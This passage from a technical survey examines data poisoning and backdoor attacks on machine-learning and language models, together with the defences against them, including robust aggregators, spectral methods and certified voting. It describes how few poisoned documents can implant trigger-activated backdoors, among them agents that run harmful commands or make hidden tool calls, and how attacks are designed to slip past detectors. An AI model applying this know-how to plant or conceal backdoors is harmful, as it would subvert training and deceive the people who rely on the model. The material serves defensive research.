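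This guarantee is much stronger than a guarantee of a small gradient, because it puts the learned weights near the right ones. Extending it to a deep network would be difficult. The guarantee assumes an attacker who can change only the labels, not the inputs or the gradients. A network with a hidden layer also has no unique set of right weights, since swapping two hidden neurons changes the parameters but not the output.

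The theorem also requires the inputs to be well spread and not too extreme. For a single neuron, these are conditions on the data, but in a deep network, the inputs to later neurons are the outputs of earlier ones, which the attacker can influence throughout training.

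## Poisoned training examples compared with forged gradients

Most of the guarantees so far allow for an attacker who can send any vector as a gradient. A data poisoner has to find an example whose gradient is harmful, and that gradient changes as the model trains. This hardly restricts the attacker in linear regression, but it makes poisoning much weaker in neural networks unless the attacker can redesign the examples throughout training.

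### One example can control a linear model

Linear regression predicts a number y from an input vector x as αᵀx, a weighted sum of the inputs with the parameters α as weights. With the loss ½(αᵀx − y)², the gradient for one example is

(αᵀx − y)·x.

According to the gradient inversion lemma, for any parameters α and any vector g there is an example whose gradient is exactly g. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves this with an example whose input is g and whose label is αᵀg − 1. For that input, the model predicts αᵀg, which is 1 more than the label, so the gradient is 1 × g = g.

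One planted example is therefore enough to control an undefended model. Suppose the honest examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), which a slope of 2 fits perfectly, and the attacker wants a slope of −1. At that slope the honest gradients add up to −42. To cancel them, the attacker needs a gradient of +42, so the lemma gives an input of 42 and a label of −43. The least-squares slope for all four examples is then exactly −1.

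The planted input is far larger than the honest ones, and it would have to be 42,000 to outweigh a thousand times as much honest data. Hoang notes that limiting the inputs prevents this kind of inversion. In linear regression the labels need a limit too, because an input of 3 with a label of −17 also has a gradient of 42. If inputs must lie between −3 and 3 and labels between −6 and 6, no example can have a gradient above 9 at the attacker's slope, so the attacker needs five planted examples to outweigh three honest ones.

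Hoang also states the lemma for logistic regression, but it is only partly true there. When a logistic model already classifies an example correctly and with confidence, the example has almost no gradient. Take a model with one parameter and two honest examples, both with input 1, one labeled 1 and the other labeled 0. If the attacker wants the parameter to be 10, the honest gradients there add up to about 1. A single planted example can cancel at most 0.028 of this, however large its input, so the attacker needs 36 of them.

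### An equivalence for convex models

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove a much more general result for personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model and all users share a global one. Training minimises the users' losses on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between each local model and the global model.

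The theorem covers attacks that try to move the global model to a chosen target. If an attacker can do this with forged gradients that converge to a fixed vector, the attacker can also get as close as desired to the target with poisoned data, and vice versa. The theorem requires convex losses and a constant step size. It also requires that any user who supplies enough consistent data can obtain the local model that fits those data.

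The proof finds the local model the attacker needs, then constructs data that produces it. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and the penalty is the squared distance. The global model is then the average of the local ones. To move it to 1, the attacker needs a local model of 11, since 11/11 = 1. The attacker invents inputs, labels them as a model with parameter 11 would, and submits enough of them for the system to learn that model. The attacker can then follow the training procedure honestly and even show the server the data.

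If the penalty is an unsquared distance, each user's pull on the global model is limited, as in the geometric median. The global model in this example would stay at 0. The equivalence still applies, so a defence that limits the effect of forged gradients also limits the effect of poisoned data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the squared version on a linear classifier for MNIST. The attacker wanted the model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. Ten honest users held 60,000 images between them, and adding 2,000 poisoned images was enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker generated random images close to the boundaries between classes, where labels provide the most information about the attacker's model. But these images had pixel values outside the normal range. An equally effective attack with valid pixel values needed significantly more data.

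The equivalence between poisoned examples and forged gradients does not extend to whole deep networks, because the data do not determine a unique set of correct parameters for them. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that their theory essentially applies if the earlier layers are fixed and training changes only the last one. To achieve the same attack with poisoned examples instead of forged gradients, the attacker must then produce inputs that the earlier layers convert into the required vectors.

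### Turning forged gradients into images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If a network has 1.6 million parameters, changing one image can move its gradient in at most 3,072 of 1.6 million directions. Twenty images provide 61,440 adjustable numbers, still far too few to produce an arbitrary gradient, so an attacker can only look for images whose gradients come close to a harmful one.

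Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, did this for a convolutional network of that size. At every training step, the attacker calculates a forged gradient and adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until their average gradient resembles it. The attacker knows the current parameters but not the other examples in the batch, so estimates the honest gradient from separate data of the same kind.

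Three of four training runs with ordinary gradient descent and plain averaging diverged when 1% of each batch consisted of poisoned images that imitated the small shift of *A Little Is Enough*. This was the first time that data poisoning had reduced a neural network to random guessing. Images that imitated a gradient opposite to the honest one only slightly slowed training at that share, although forging the same gradient reduced accuracy to 10%.

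The attack on accuracy failed against the Adam optimiser. The best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to about 66% with 1% of the examples poisoned, and to about 62% with 20%. With 20% poisoned, training took 17 to 34 epochs (passes through the data) to reach its best accuracy, compared with 4 without an attack. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's rescaling of the gradients prevents the sudden divergence seen with ordinary gradient descent. Forged gradients still reduced accuracy to 10% under Adam, even with 1% contamination, so Adam is not a general defence.

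MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% corruption, was not a reliable defence either. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, it kept 91% of the images that imitated the small shift, and accuracy fell drastically. It almost never kept images that imitated the opposing gradient. Poisoned data can therefore exploit some of the same weaknesses in robust aggregators that forged gradients do.

The more closely the poisoned images had to resemble real ones, the less damage they did. The attacker also needs the current parameters and a way to insert new images at every step. A hostile participant in federated learning may have both, but someone who posts images on a website and waits for a company to collect them has neither.

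### Why planted examples often do little harm

Bouaziz and colleagues report that earlier poisoning attacks on networks, including one that Lu, Kamath and Yu published in 2022, reduced accuracy only slightly. In those attacks, the poisoner prepared the examples once, before training. Once the network learns to fit such examples, their gradients shrink towards zero and they have much less effect on training. A flexible network may be able to fit them without changing its predictions for ordinary inputs. Forged gradients don't weaken this way, because the attacker can send a new one of any length at each step.

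Random label errors do even less, because they mostly cancel. Suppose that a network has ten classes and, at the start of training, gives each a probability of 10%. For an image with the right label, the gradient with respect to the network's ten output scores is −0.9 for the correct class and +0.1 for each of the others. (The sign is negative because training moves against the gradient and so raises the score.) If 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors fall equally on the other nine classes, the average for the correct class is

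0.8 × (−0.9) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.70,

and the average for each of the others is +0.078. Both are 78% of their former values. The network passes these numbers back through its layers linearly, so the expected gradient of every parameter also shrinks to 78%. The first step is shorter but has the same direction. The gradient would vanish only if 90% of the labels were wrong.

Systematic errors are more harmful. If an attacker relabels 3s as 6s, "6" becomes the more common label for 3s once more than half of them have changed. Even a minority of wrong labels can do harm. In a test by Yin and colleagues, one machine in ten relabelled every digit y as 9 − y. Nine in ten labels for each digit were still right, but the network lost 17 percentage points of accuracy under plain averaging. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024)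 used the same relabelling and found that networks stayed close to normal accuracy when every participant had a similar mix of digits. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, so the damage may depend on those as well as on the share of wrong labels.

### Choosing which labels to change

An attacker who sees the model can choose labels so that the errors do not cancel. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested an attacker who can change only a limited number of labels in each round. For every example whose label it can change, the attacker calculates how far each false label would push the average gradient in the direction opposite to the honest one, then makes the most harmful changes. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the attacker's best choice for a single step of softmax regression,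 a linear classifier for several classes, when the server uses a plain mean.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these changes generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and changing even a small share of the labels did measurable damage. Access to more examples often helped the attacker more than being allowed to change a larger share of them. For example, an attacker who can choose which half of the labels to change in 20% of the data has more options than one who changes every label in 10%, although both change a tenth of all labels.

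Label flipping also worked on small networks trained with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, where it did nearly as much damage as the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The comparison slightly overstates label flipping's relative strength, because the forged gradients always lay three standard deviations from the honest mean, and a smaller shift would have been harder to remove. The trimmed mean discarded the most extreme 10% of values at each end, so it would have removed nearly all the forged values when up to 10% of participants were malicious.

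Defences that look for unusual gradients may miss a label attack. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) predicts that the gradients of untargeted poisons will be large and point in the opposite direction to clean ones. But the images in a label attack are genuine, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that their label changes get past typical limits on gradient length.

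Hoang's main theorem concerns large linear models that poisoners can steer anywhere despite a robust aggregator. Hoang also suggests that changing only the labels is about √d times less harmful than designing the inputs too, where d is the number of dimensions. In a million dimensions, a randomly oriented gradient has only about a thousandth of its length along the direction the attacker wants. A designed input can point exactly in that direction. This comparison assumes that honest inputs are spread equally in all directions. Real gradients have much of their variance in a few directions, including those that separate the classes, so the difference in harm is probably much smaller for neural networks.

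### When the plain mean does better

In softmax regression, changing a label has a limited effect on the gradient, which is the vector of score errors multiplied by the input. A false label adds 1 to one score error and subtracts 1 from another, which changes the gradient by √2 times the length of the input. If 10% of the examples have false labels, the plain mean of the gradients moves by at most 0.14 times the length of the longest input. Networks have no such fixed limit, because their weights can magnify the change, but Peng and colleagues found that the change stayed bounded in their experiments.

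A robust aggregator can do more damage than this by discarding honest participants. Suppose ten honest participants each hold images of a different digit, and the network again starts by giving each digit a probability of 10%. For the score of the digit 3, the participant with the 3s has an average gradient of −0.9 and the other nine have +0.1. The plain mean is 0, which is correct because all digits are equally common. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values removes the −0.9 and returns +0.1. The same happens for every digit, so the trimmed mean always discards the value from the only participant whose images can teach the network to recognise that digit.

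Peng and colleagues compared the resulting error bounds. They assume that false labels shift a gradient by at most roughly ξ, the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and the mean of the honest gradients. This assumption is reasonable when participants hold very different data. The table shows the part of the bound on the squared gradient that remains after long training, as a multiple of ξ² with constants omitted. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the vector farthest from the current mean.

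| Rule | Formula | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | ε² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | ε²/(1 − 2ε)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | ε²/(1 − 3ε)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | ε | 0.10 | 0.30 |

They also prove that no method that treats participants alike can do better than order ε² under these conditions. The plain mean reaches that order for any share of poisoned participants.

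In their experiments, one of ten participants had false labels. The attacker either changed each label y to 9 − y or replaced it with the class to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. When each participant held a single class, the plain mean gave the best accuracy for softmax regression and for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the trimmed mean failed on the networks. No rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack. One reason is that the attacker held every image of one class, so the network was never trained on that class with its true label.

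The ranking changed when participants had similar data. When the data was evenly divided, the plain mean was clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression on digits, while most rules did about equally well for networks. The mean's advantage therefore depends on honest participants having very different data. Peng and colleagues did not test the standard filter, which might also discard honest participants when each holds a single class.

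The result also depends on the attacker computing gradients correctly from the false labels. A company can ensure this by computing every gradient itself, but a server that collects gradients from strangers' machines may receive forged ones, and a single forged gradient is still enough to make the plain mean fail.

### RandEigen in centralised training

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen against two poisoning attacks in centralised training on MNIST. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) describes the first, gradient matching. The attacker makes nearly invisible changes to a small share of the training images, leaving their labels correct, so that their gradient points in the same direction as one that would teach the network to misclassify a chosen test image. The second, a subpopulation attack, aims to cause errors on a chosen group of inputs. Both attacks are targeted and work with less than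 5% of the data poisoned.

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | None | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Gradient matching | RandEigen | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| Subpopulation | None | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Subpopulation | RandEigen | 92.5% | 3.1% |

RandEigen almost completely stopped both attacks and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Lee and colleagues attribute its success to the poisoned examples' gradients, which were outliers along the direction of largest variance. Their plots cover only the first training step, so they do not show whether the gradients remained outliers later.

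Neither attack was adaptive. Both date from 2020, five years before RandEigen, and Lee and colleagues ran them with the settings and models recommended in the original papers. Defending is also much easier on MNIST than on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which Geiping demonstrated gradient matching.

An adaptive poisoner could adjust the images so that their gradients stay within the range of honest gradients along the high-variance directions but still push the model towards the chosen error. Bouaziz and colleagues' attack on MultiKrum shows that poisoned images can pass a robust aggregator's test, although MultiKrum is a weaker rule and their attacker could redesign the images at every step.

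Random batches cause a further difficulty in centralised training. Suppose 5% of the data is poisoned and each batch has 64 examples. About one batch in ten will contain six or more poisoned examples, more than the 1/12 share that RandEigen's theorem allows. Larger batches would make this rarer, but the trainer would have to compute and store more separate gradients at every step.

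## Attacks that succeed while barely moving the average

RandEigen stopped the two targeted attacks because the planted examples' gradients were outliers. The argument's fifth premise is that harmful vectors are always outliers, because an attacker has to shift the average gradient to do harm. This is roughly right for attacks on overall accuracy but false for backdoors. A bound on the bias limits how far an attacker can push training on honest data as a whole, but it doesn't limit what the model does with inputs that honest data never contains.

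### A word that honest emails never use

Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and converts this score into p, the probability that the email is legitimate. Ordinary spam scores −4, so p is about 2%. An attacker picks a nonsense word, adds it to some spam, and gets those emails into the training data labeled "legitimate". One email in each batch of 100 is planted, so ε = 0.01.

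The gradient of the loss with respect to w, the nonsense word's weight, is

(p − y)·z,

where y is 1 for emails labelled legitimate and 0 for the rest, and z is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. For every honest email z is 0, so the gradient is exactly 0 whatever the value of w. For the planted email it is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. The batch average is −0.0098, and with a step size of 0.1 each step raises w by about 0.001. Nothing pushes it back down. If the other weights stay fixed, w reaches 4 after about 5,000 steps, at which point spam containing the word has an even chance of passing as legitimate. After about 13,400 steps w is 6 and p is 88%.

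A robust average would not prevent this attack. If the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in their most variable direction, filtering's bound on the error is √0.01 = 0.1, ten times the shift that the planted emails cause. The planted emails add less than 0.01 to the variance along the word's coordinate, so that coordinate is never the direction of largest variance.

The theorems about training also hold. Honest loss does not depend on w, so it is the same at w = 0 and w = 6. The b/m limit on how far a bias of b can move the parameters does not constrain w, because the curvature m is 0 in that direction.

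The attack would fail if the word were common. Suppose the word also appears in honest spam that makes up 10% of all emails, while the poisoned emails make up 1%. Let p be the model's predicted probability that an email containing the word is not spam. The honest spam lowers p and the poisoned emails raise it, and training settles where the two effects balance, at 0.10·p = 0.01·(1 − p). This gives p of about 9%, so the model still classifies these emails as spam.

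The example also suggests that the number of planted emails matters more than their share. Only planted emails move w, and the attacker needs about 13,400 of them among 1.34 million emails. If the trainer collects 100 times as much honest email and trains on all of it once, ε falls to 0.01% and the bound for filtering falls to 0.01, but w still ends at 6.

Real networks show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to a single class, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more marked images a network had trained on, the more strongly it assigned that class to other marked images. Its output on unmarked images did not change.

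Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their RandEigen paper that limiting the bias is not a complete defence, because an attack might reach its goal without biasing any single training step by much. They leave such attacks out of scope. The backdoors that RandEigen stopped in their tests produced gradients much larger than the honest ones, which is common among published attacks but not necessary.

### 250 documents

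Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

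The attack aimed only to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document consisted of a short piece of normal text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference.

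The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, the corrupt fraction ε is therefore 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. RandEigen's theorem allows a fraction of up to 1/12, about 50,000 times as much. Filtering's bound σ√ε is 0.0013σ for the larger model, so the backdoor works even though the attacker has almost no influence by that measure.

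The poison is also absent from most training steps. If a batch held 2 million tokens, the largest model would take 130,000 steps, and at most 250 of them would include a poisoned document. A robust aggregator would have nothing to remove in the other 99.8%. In an affected batch, it would have to find one document that makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens. It might find the poison used here, since random tokens are hard to predict and probably produce unusual gradients. But it would need to store a separate gradient for every document, and poisoned text doesn't have to be gibberish.

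Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with other aims. They resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, although the attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on that backdoor.

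Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When the Pythia model trained on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps, the language switch slowly became less reliable. In the spam example, w never falls once the planted emails stop, but a network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor by accident. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

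### Follow-ups in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a much more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger.

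The result depended heavily on the trigger. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string inserted into other text, it did so on 10.5%. The agents practically never ran the command without a trigger, and their scores on standard tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

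Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string. When 2,500 poisoned documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run at 0.1%. This attack used ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment and had a far weaker effect, so 250 documents is not a general threshold. The 1.4% comes from a single run, though, and a run with more poison (0.01%) reached only 0.8%. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so these experiments don't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the clean data grows.

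*SilentCall* (2026) does vary the amount of clean data, though only about fourfold. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This threshold is several times higher than 250, but it is again a count of poisoned examples rather than a share of the data.

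An attacker can probably get this much text into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set for language models. That is nearly three times the largest share Hu and colleagues used.

### Looking for the trigger in a network's features

A network that has learned a backdoor contains evidence of it. To label a marked photograph of a truck as a deer, the network must give the mark enough weight to override everything else in the picture. The mark therefore has a large effect on the network's features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes from an image. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to apply robust statistics to features instead of gradients. Their method has four steps:

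1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the features of every training image with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction of largest variance, and score each image by its squared distance from the mean along it.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

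This amounts to one round of filtering in each class. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones if the two groups' mean features are at least

√(6/ε)·σ

apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² limits the variance of each group in any direction. For ε = 0.1 that is 7.7σ, and for ε = 0.01 it is 24σ. Multiplying the distance by ε gives √(6ε)·σ, which is how far the poisoned group moves the mean of its class. The guarantee thus covers only attacks that shift an average by about as much as filtering's usual bound, but the average is now one of features. At ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, the required distance would be about 1,900σ.

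In their main tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked images to a class of 5,000. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 74 to 99.9% of marked test images. The method usually removed all but a few of the poisoned images, and at worst left 57 of 250. In all 16 cases, the backdoor's success rate after retraining was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

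The same method failed on raw pixels, where clean images vary too much for a small mark to stand out. Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimisation methods from earlier work, a group that includes *Sever* and the robust gradient descent of Prasad and colleagues. The methods they tried could not reliably detect the poisoned images, which is direct evidence against the fifth premise.

### Rescaling the features first

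The direction of largest variance does not always reveal the trigger. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and 2% of the images are poisoned and lie 5 units away in the second direction. The variance is 100 in the first direction and only about 0.74 in the second, so the method checks the wrong one. If we rescale the features so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction, the overall variance is 1 in the first direction and about 3 in the second. The method then checks the second direction, where the poisoned images are easy to find because they lie ten clean standard deviations away.

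*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence on this idea. The variance of the clean features is unknown, so SPECTRE estimates it with a robust method that tolerates the poison. For d features, the theorem behind the estimate needs on the order of d²/ε² images. With the network's 4,096 features and ε = 0.05, that would be about 7 billion images, whereas a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. SPECTRE therefore reduces the features to at most about 100 directions, choosing the number automatically. It then rescales them, scores the images with quantum entropy scoring (the variant of filtering that considers all high-variance directions together), removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network.

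Hayase and colleagues compared the two defences on attacks that changed a single pixel. They also tested a version that split the poisoned images into three groups, each with a different pixel changed, to spread the evidence over several directions. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
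| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger. The method removed clean images, which increased the poisoned share of what was left.

Other groups' results for SPECTRE vary. Qi, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, 2022) ran it against six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images, and it removed at least 96% of the poisoned images every time. Khaddaj and colleagues used a different network and marked 1.5% of the whole training set. In one of their tests, networks classified 20% of marked images correctly with no defence, 20% with SPECTRE and 31% with spectral signatures.

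Researchers are still adapting these methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes spectral signatures for models that process code. Every attack it covers succeeded 100% of the time with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses SPECTRE to choose which participants to trust. A second model then trains from scratch on their data and stops early, before it can learn a backdoor from any remaining poison. In a simplified setting, this provably prevents the backdoor.

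### When poisoned features look like clean ones

Both defences assume that poisoned and clean images have clearly different features. Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to break that assumption. They arranged the poisoned data so that a network could not classify it by the trigger alone and had to use the ordinary content of each image too. The poisoned images' features then overlapped with those of clean images, leaving little for any outlier-based method to detect.

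SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poisoned images in one of these attacks and none in the other. After retraining, the backdoors still worked 69% and 95% of the time, respectively. Spectral signatures removed 13% and 10% of the poisoned images, and two other defences that look for separate clusters removed none. The attacker controlled only the training data.

Disguising the poison can make an attack less reliable. Without any defence, one of the adaptive attacks worked 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the standard attack it was based on. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger. Defences based on features can therefore force an attacker to use less poison and accept a less reliable backdoor. They cannot rule out a backdoor, though, and these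 attacks used only 150 poisoned images in a set of 50,000.

### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than a flaw in any particular defence. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so every label was still correct. Networks trained on this data tended to classify other things as cats when the researchers added a hat. The hat works as a backdoor, but a dataset nobody had tampered with might look the same if it included photographs of cats wearing hats.

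Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the photograph shows. On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to an image makes the label "deer" more likely.

As in the keyboard example, the same data can have an innocent or a malicious origin, and a detector with access only to the data cannot tell which. Robust statistics avoids this difficulty by assuming something about the honest distribution, such as limited variance. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost nothing comparable is known about how photographs are distributed. Every defence must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack. SPECTRE assumes separate features, some other defences assume a small trigger, and others assume that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones. An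 attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

This argument rules out a detector that works for all data and all triggers, but a detector could still work in practice if it relies on an assumption that holds often enough. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each additional example changes the model's output most. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that one instead.

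Their defence estimates the effect of each training example from 100,000 networks trained on random subsets, then removes the tenth of the data that looks most suspicious (a fifth in one case). In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the retrained networks classified 83 to 85% of marked images correctly, nearly the same as for unmarked ones. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one test the assumption failed at first, because the data contained so many marked images that adding more no longer changed the output. Training on smaller subsets fixed this. The method requires too many training runs to be used on large models.

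### Votes among models trained on separate data

Another approach is to limit the influence of any small set of examples, without trying to detect the bad ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of k parts according to its content. It then trains a separate classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote on every new input.

A planted example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "stop sign" for an image and the other 300 vote "speed limit". An attacker would have to change 200 votes to produce a tie. If the attacker planted at most 199 examples, the result is certain to be the same as it would have been without the attack. This certificate requires no assumptions about the gradients, the features or the trigger.

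The certificate also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, provided that the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data. It can't protect against the tennis ball. Each certificate applies to a single input, so some test images may be certified against 199 planted examples and others against none.

One version of the method certifies at least half of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against more than 600 false labels (1% of the training set), with an overall accuracy above 93%. The best earlier method had an accuracy below 60% and could not certify most images against even 200 false labels. But this version assumes that only the training labels may be false, so it does not cover an attacker who adds marks to images.

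*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller pieces and combines them into larger, overlapping training sets. As a result, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of German traffic signs, while accuracy on clean data stayed the same.

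These methods lose accuracy because each classifier trains on so little data, about 50 images if 50,000 are split into 1,000 parts. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the loss is significant, and that the methods can certify predictions against only a very small number of poisoned examples if accuracy is to stay competitive. The loss is greatest for rare features. If a bird appears in only 100 training images, at least 900 of the 1,000 classifiers have never seen it, so the majority is unlikely to recognise it.

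The drawbacks would be far greater for a language model. Even with a unanimous vote, ruling out the effect of 250 planted documents requires splitting the training data into at least 501 parts. The 260 billion tokens behind the 13-billion-parameter model would leave about 520 million for each part, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The models would also need some way to vote on open-ended text. Finally, an answer that no 250 documents can change cannot depend on a fact that appears in only 250 honest ones.

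## The argument that larger models are harder to protect

Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant a backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Two theoretical papers make a stronger claim, that protection must get harder as models grow. If they are right, no guarantee for training can hold at every dimension d, although robust statistics has such a guarantee for estimating means. But in one paper, d enters only through an assumption about how far apart honest users' gradients are. The other proves that d matters, but only for linear models trained with two weak aggregators.

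### When honest users disagree

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that nobody can train a large model that is both highly accurate and secure. Their case about poisoning has four premises:

1. Large models learn from data that many users supply, and some of those users are malicious.
2. Training on such data is at least as hard as estimating the mean of the honest users' vectors.
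3. If f of the n users are malicious and the honest vectors can lie anywhere within a distance Δ of some centre, no estimator can guarantee an error below fΔ/(n − f).
4. Δ grows in proportion to √d, so the unavoidable error does too.

The second premise has a short proof if "training" means solving every possible learning problem. Suppose each user holds one vector x, and that user's loss is the squared distance between x and the parameters. The mean of the users' vectors minimises the total loss, so a method that is secure on every problem must estimate means securely. This doesn't show that training a particular network securely is as hard as estimating a mean securely.

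The third premise follows from comparing two scenarios. Suppose one of 1,000 users is malicious and, on some line through the centre, 999 users send the point −Δ and one sends +Δ. In the first scenario, the malicious user sent +Δ, so the honest mean is −Δ. In the second, the malicious user is one of the 999, so the honest users are 998 at −Δ and one at +Δ, and their mean is −Δ + 2Δ/999. The server receives the same vectors in both scenarios and must give the same answer, so in one of them it is off by at least Δ/999. With f malicious users among n, the same comparison gives an error of at least fΔ/(n − f).

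For a model with 10¹² parameters, √d is a million. If Δ is also a million and one user in a thousand is malicious, the error is at least 1,001, and its square is about 10⁶, the figure El-Mhamdi and colleagues give. They consider one in a thousand extremely optimistic, since Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

### Where the number of parameters enters

The whole proof takes place on a single line, and d does not appear in it. The error of 1,001 is large only because Δ is large. It is 0.1% of Δ, as it would be for a model with one parameter.

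For training, it is useful to compare the error with the length of the mean gradient. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, a typical honest vector was ten times as long as the mean gradient. At that ratio, one malicious user in a thousand can force an error of about 1% of the gradient's length, and the error reaches the full length when 9% of users are malicious. These percentages are the same for a trillion parameters unless the spread of the honest vectors grows faster than the mean gradient. Aach and colleagues compared language models with between 22 million and 1 billion parameters at the same loss and saw no sign of that.

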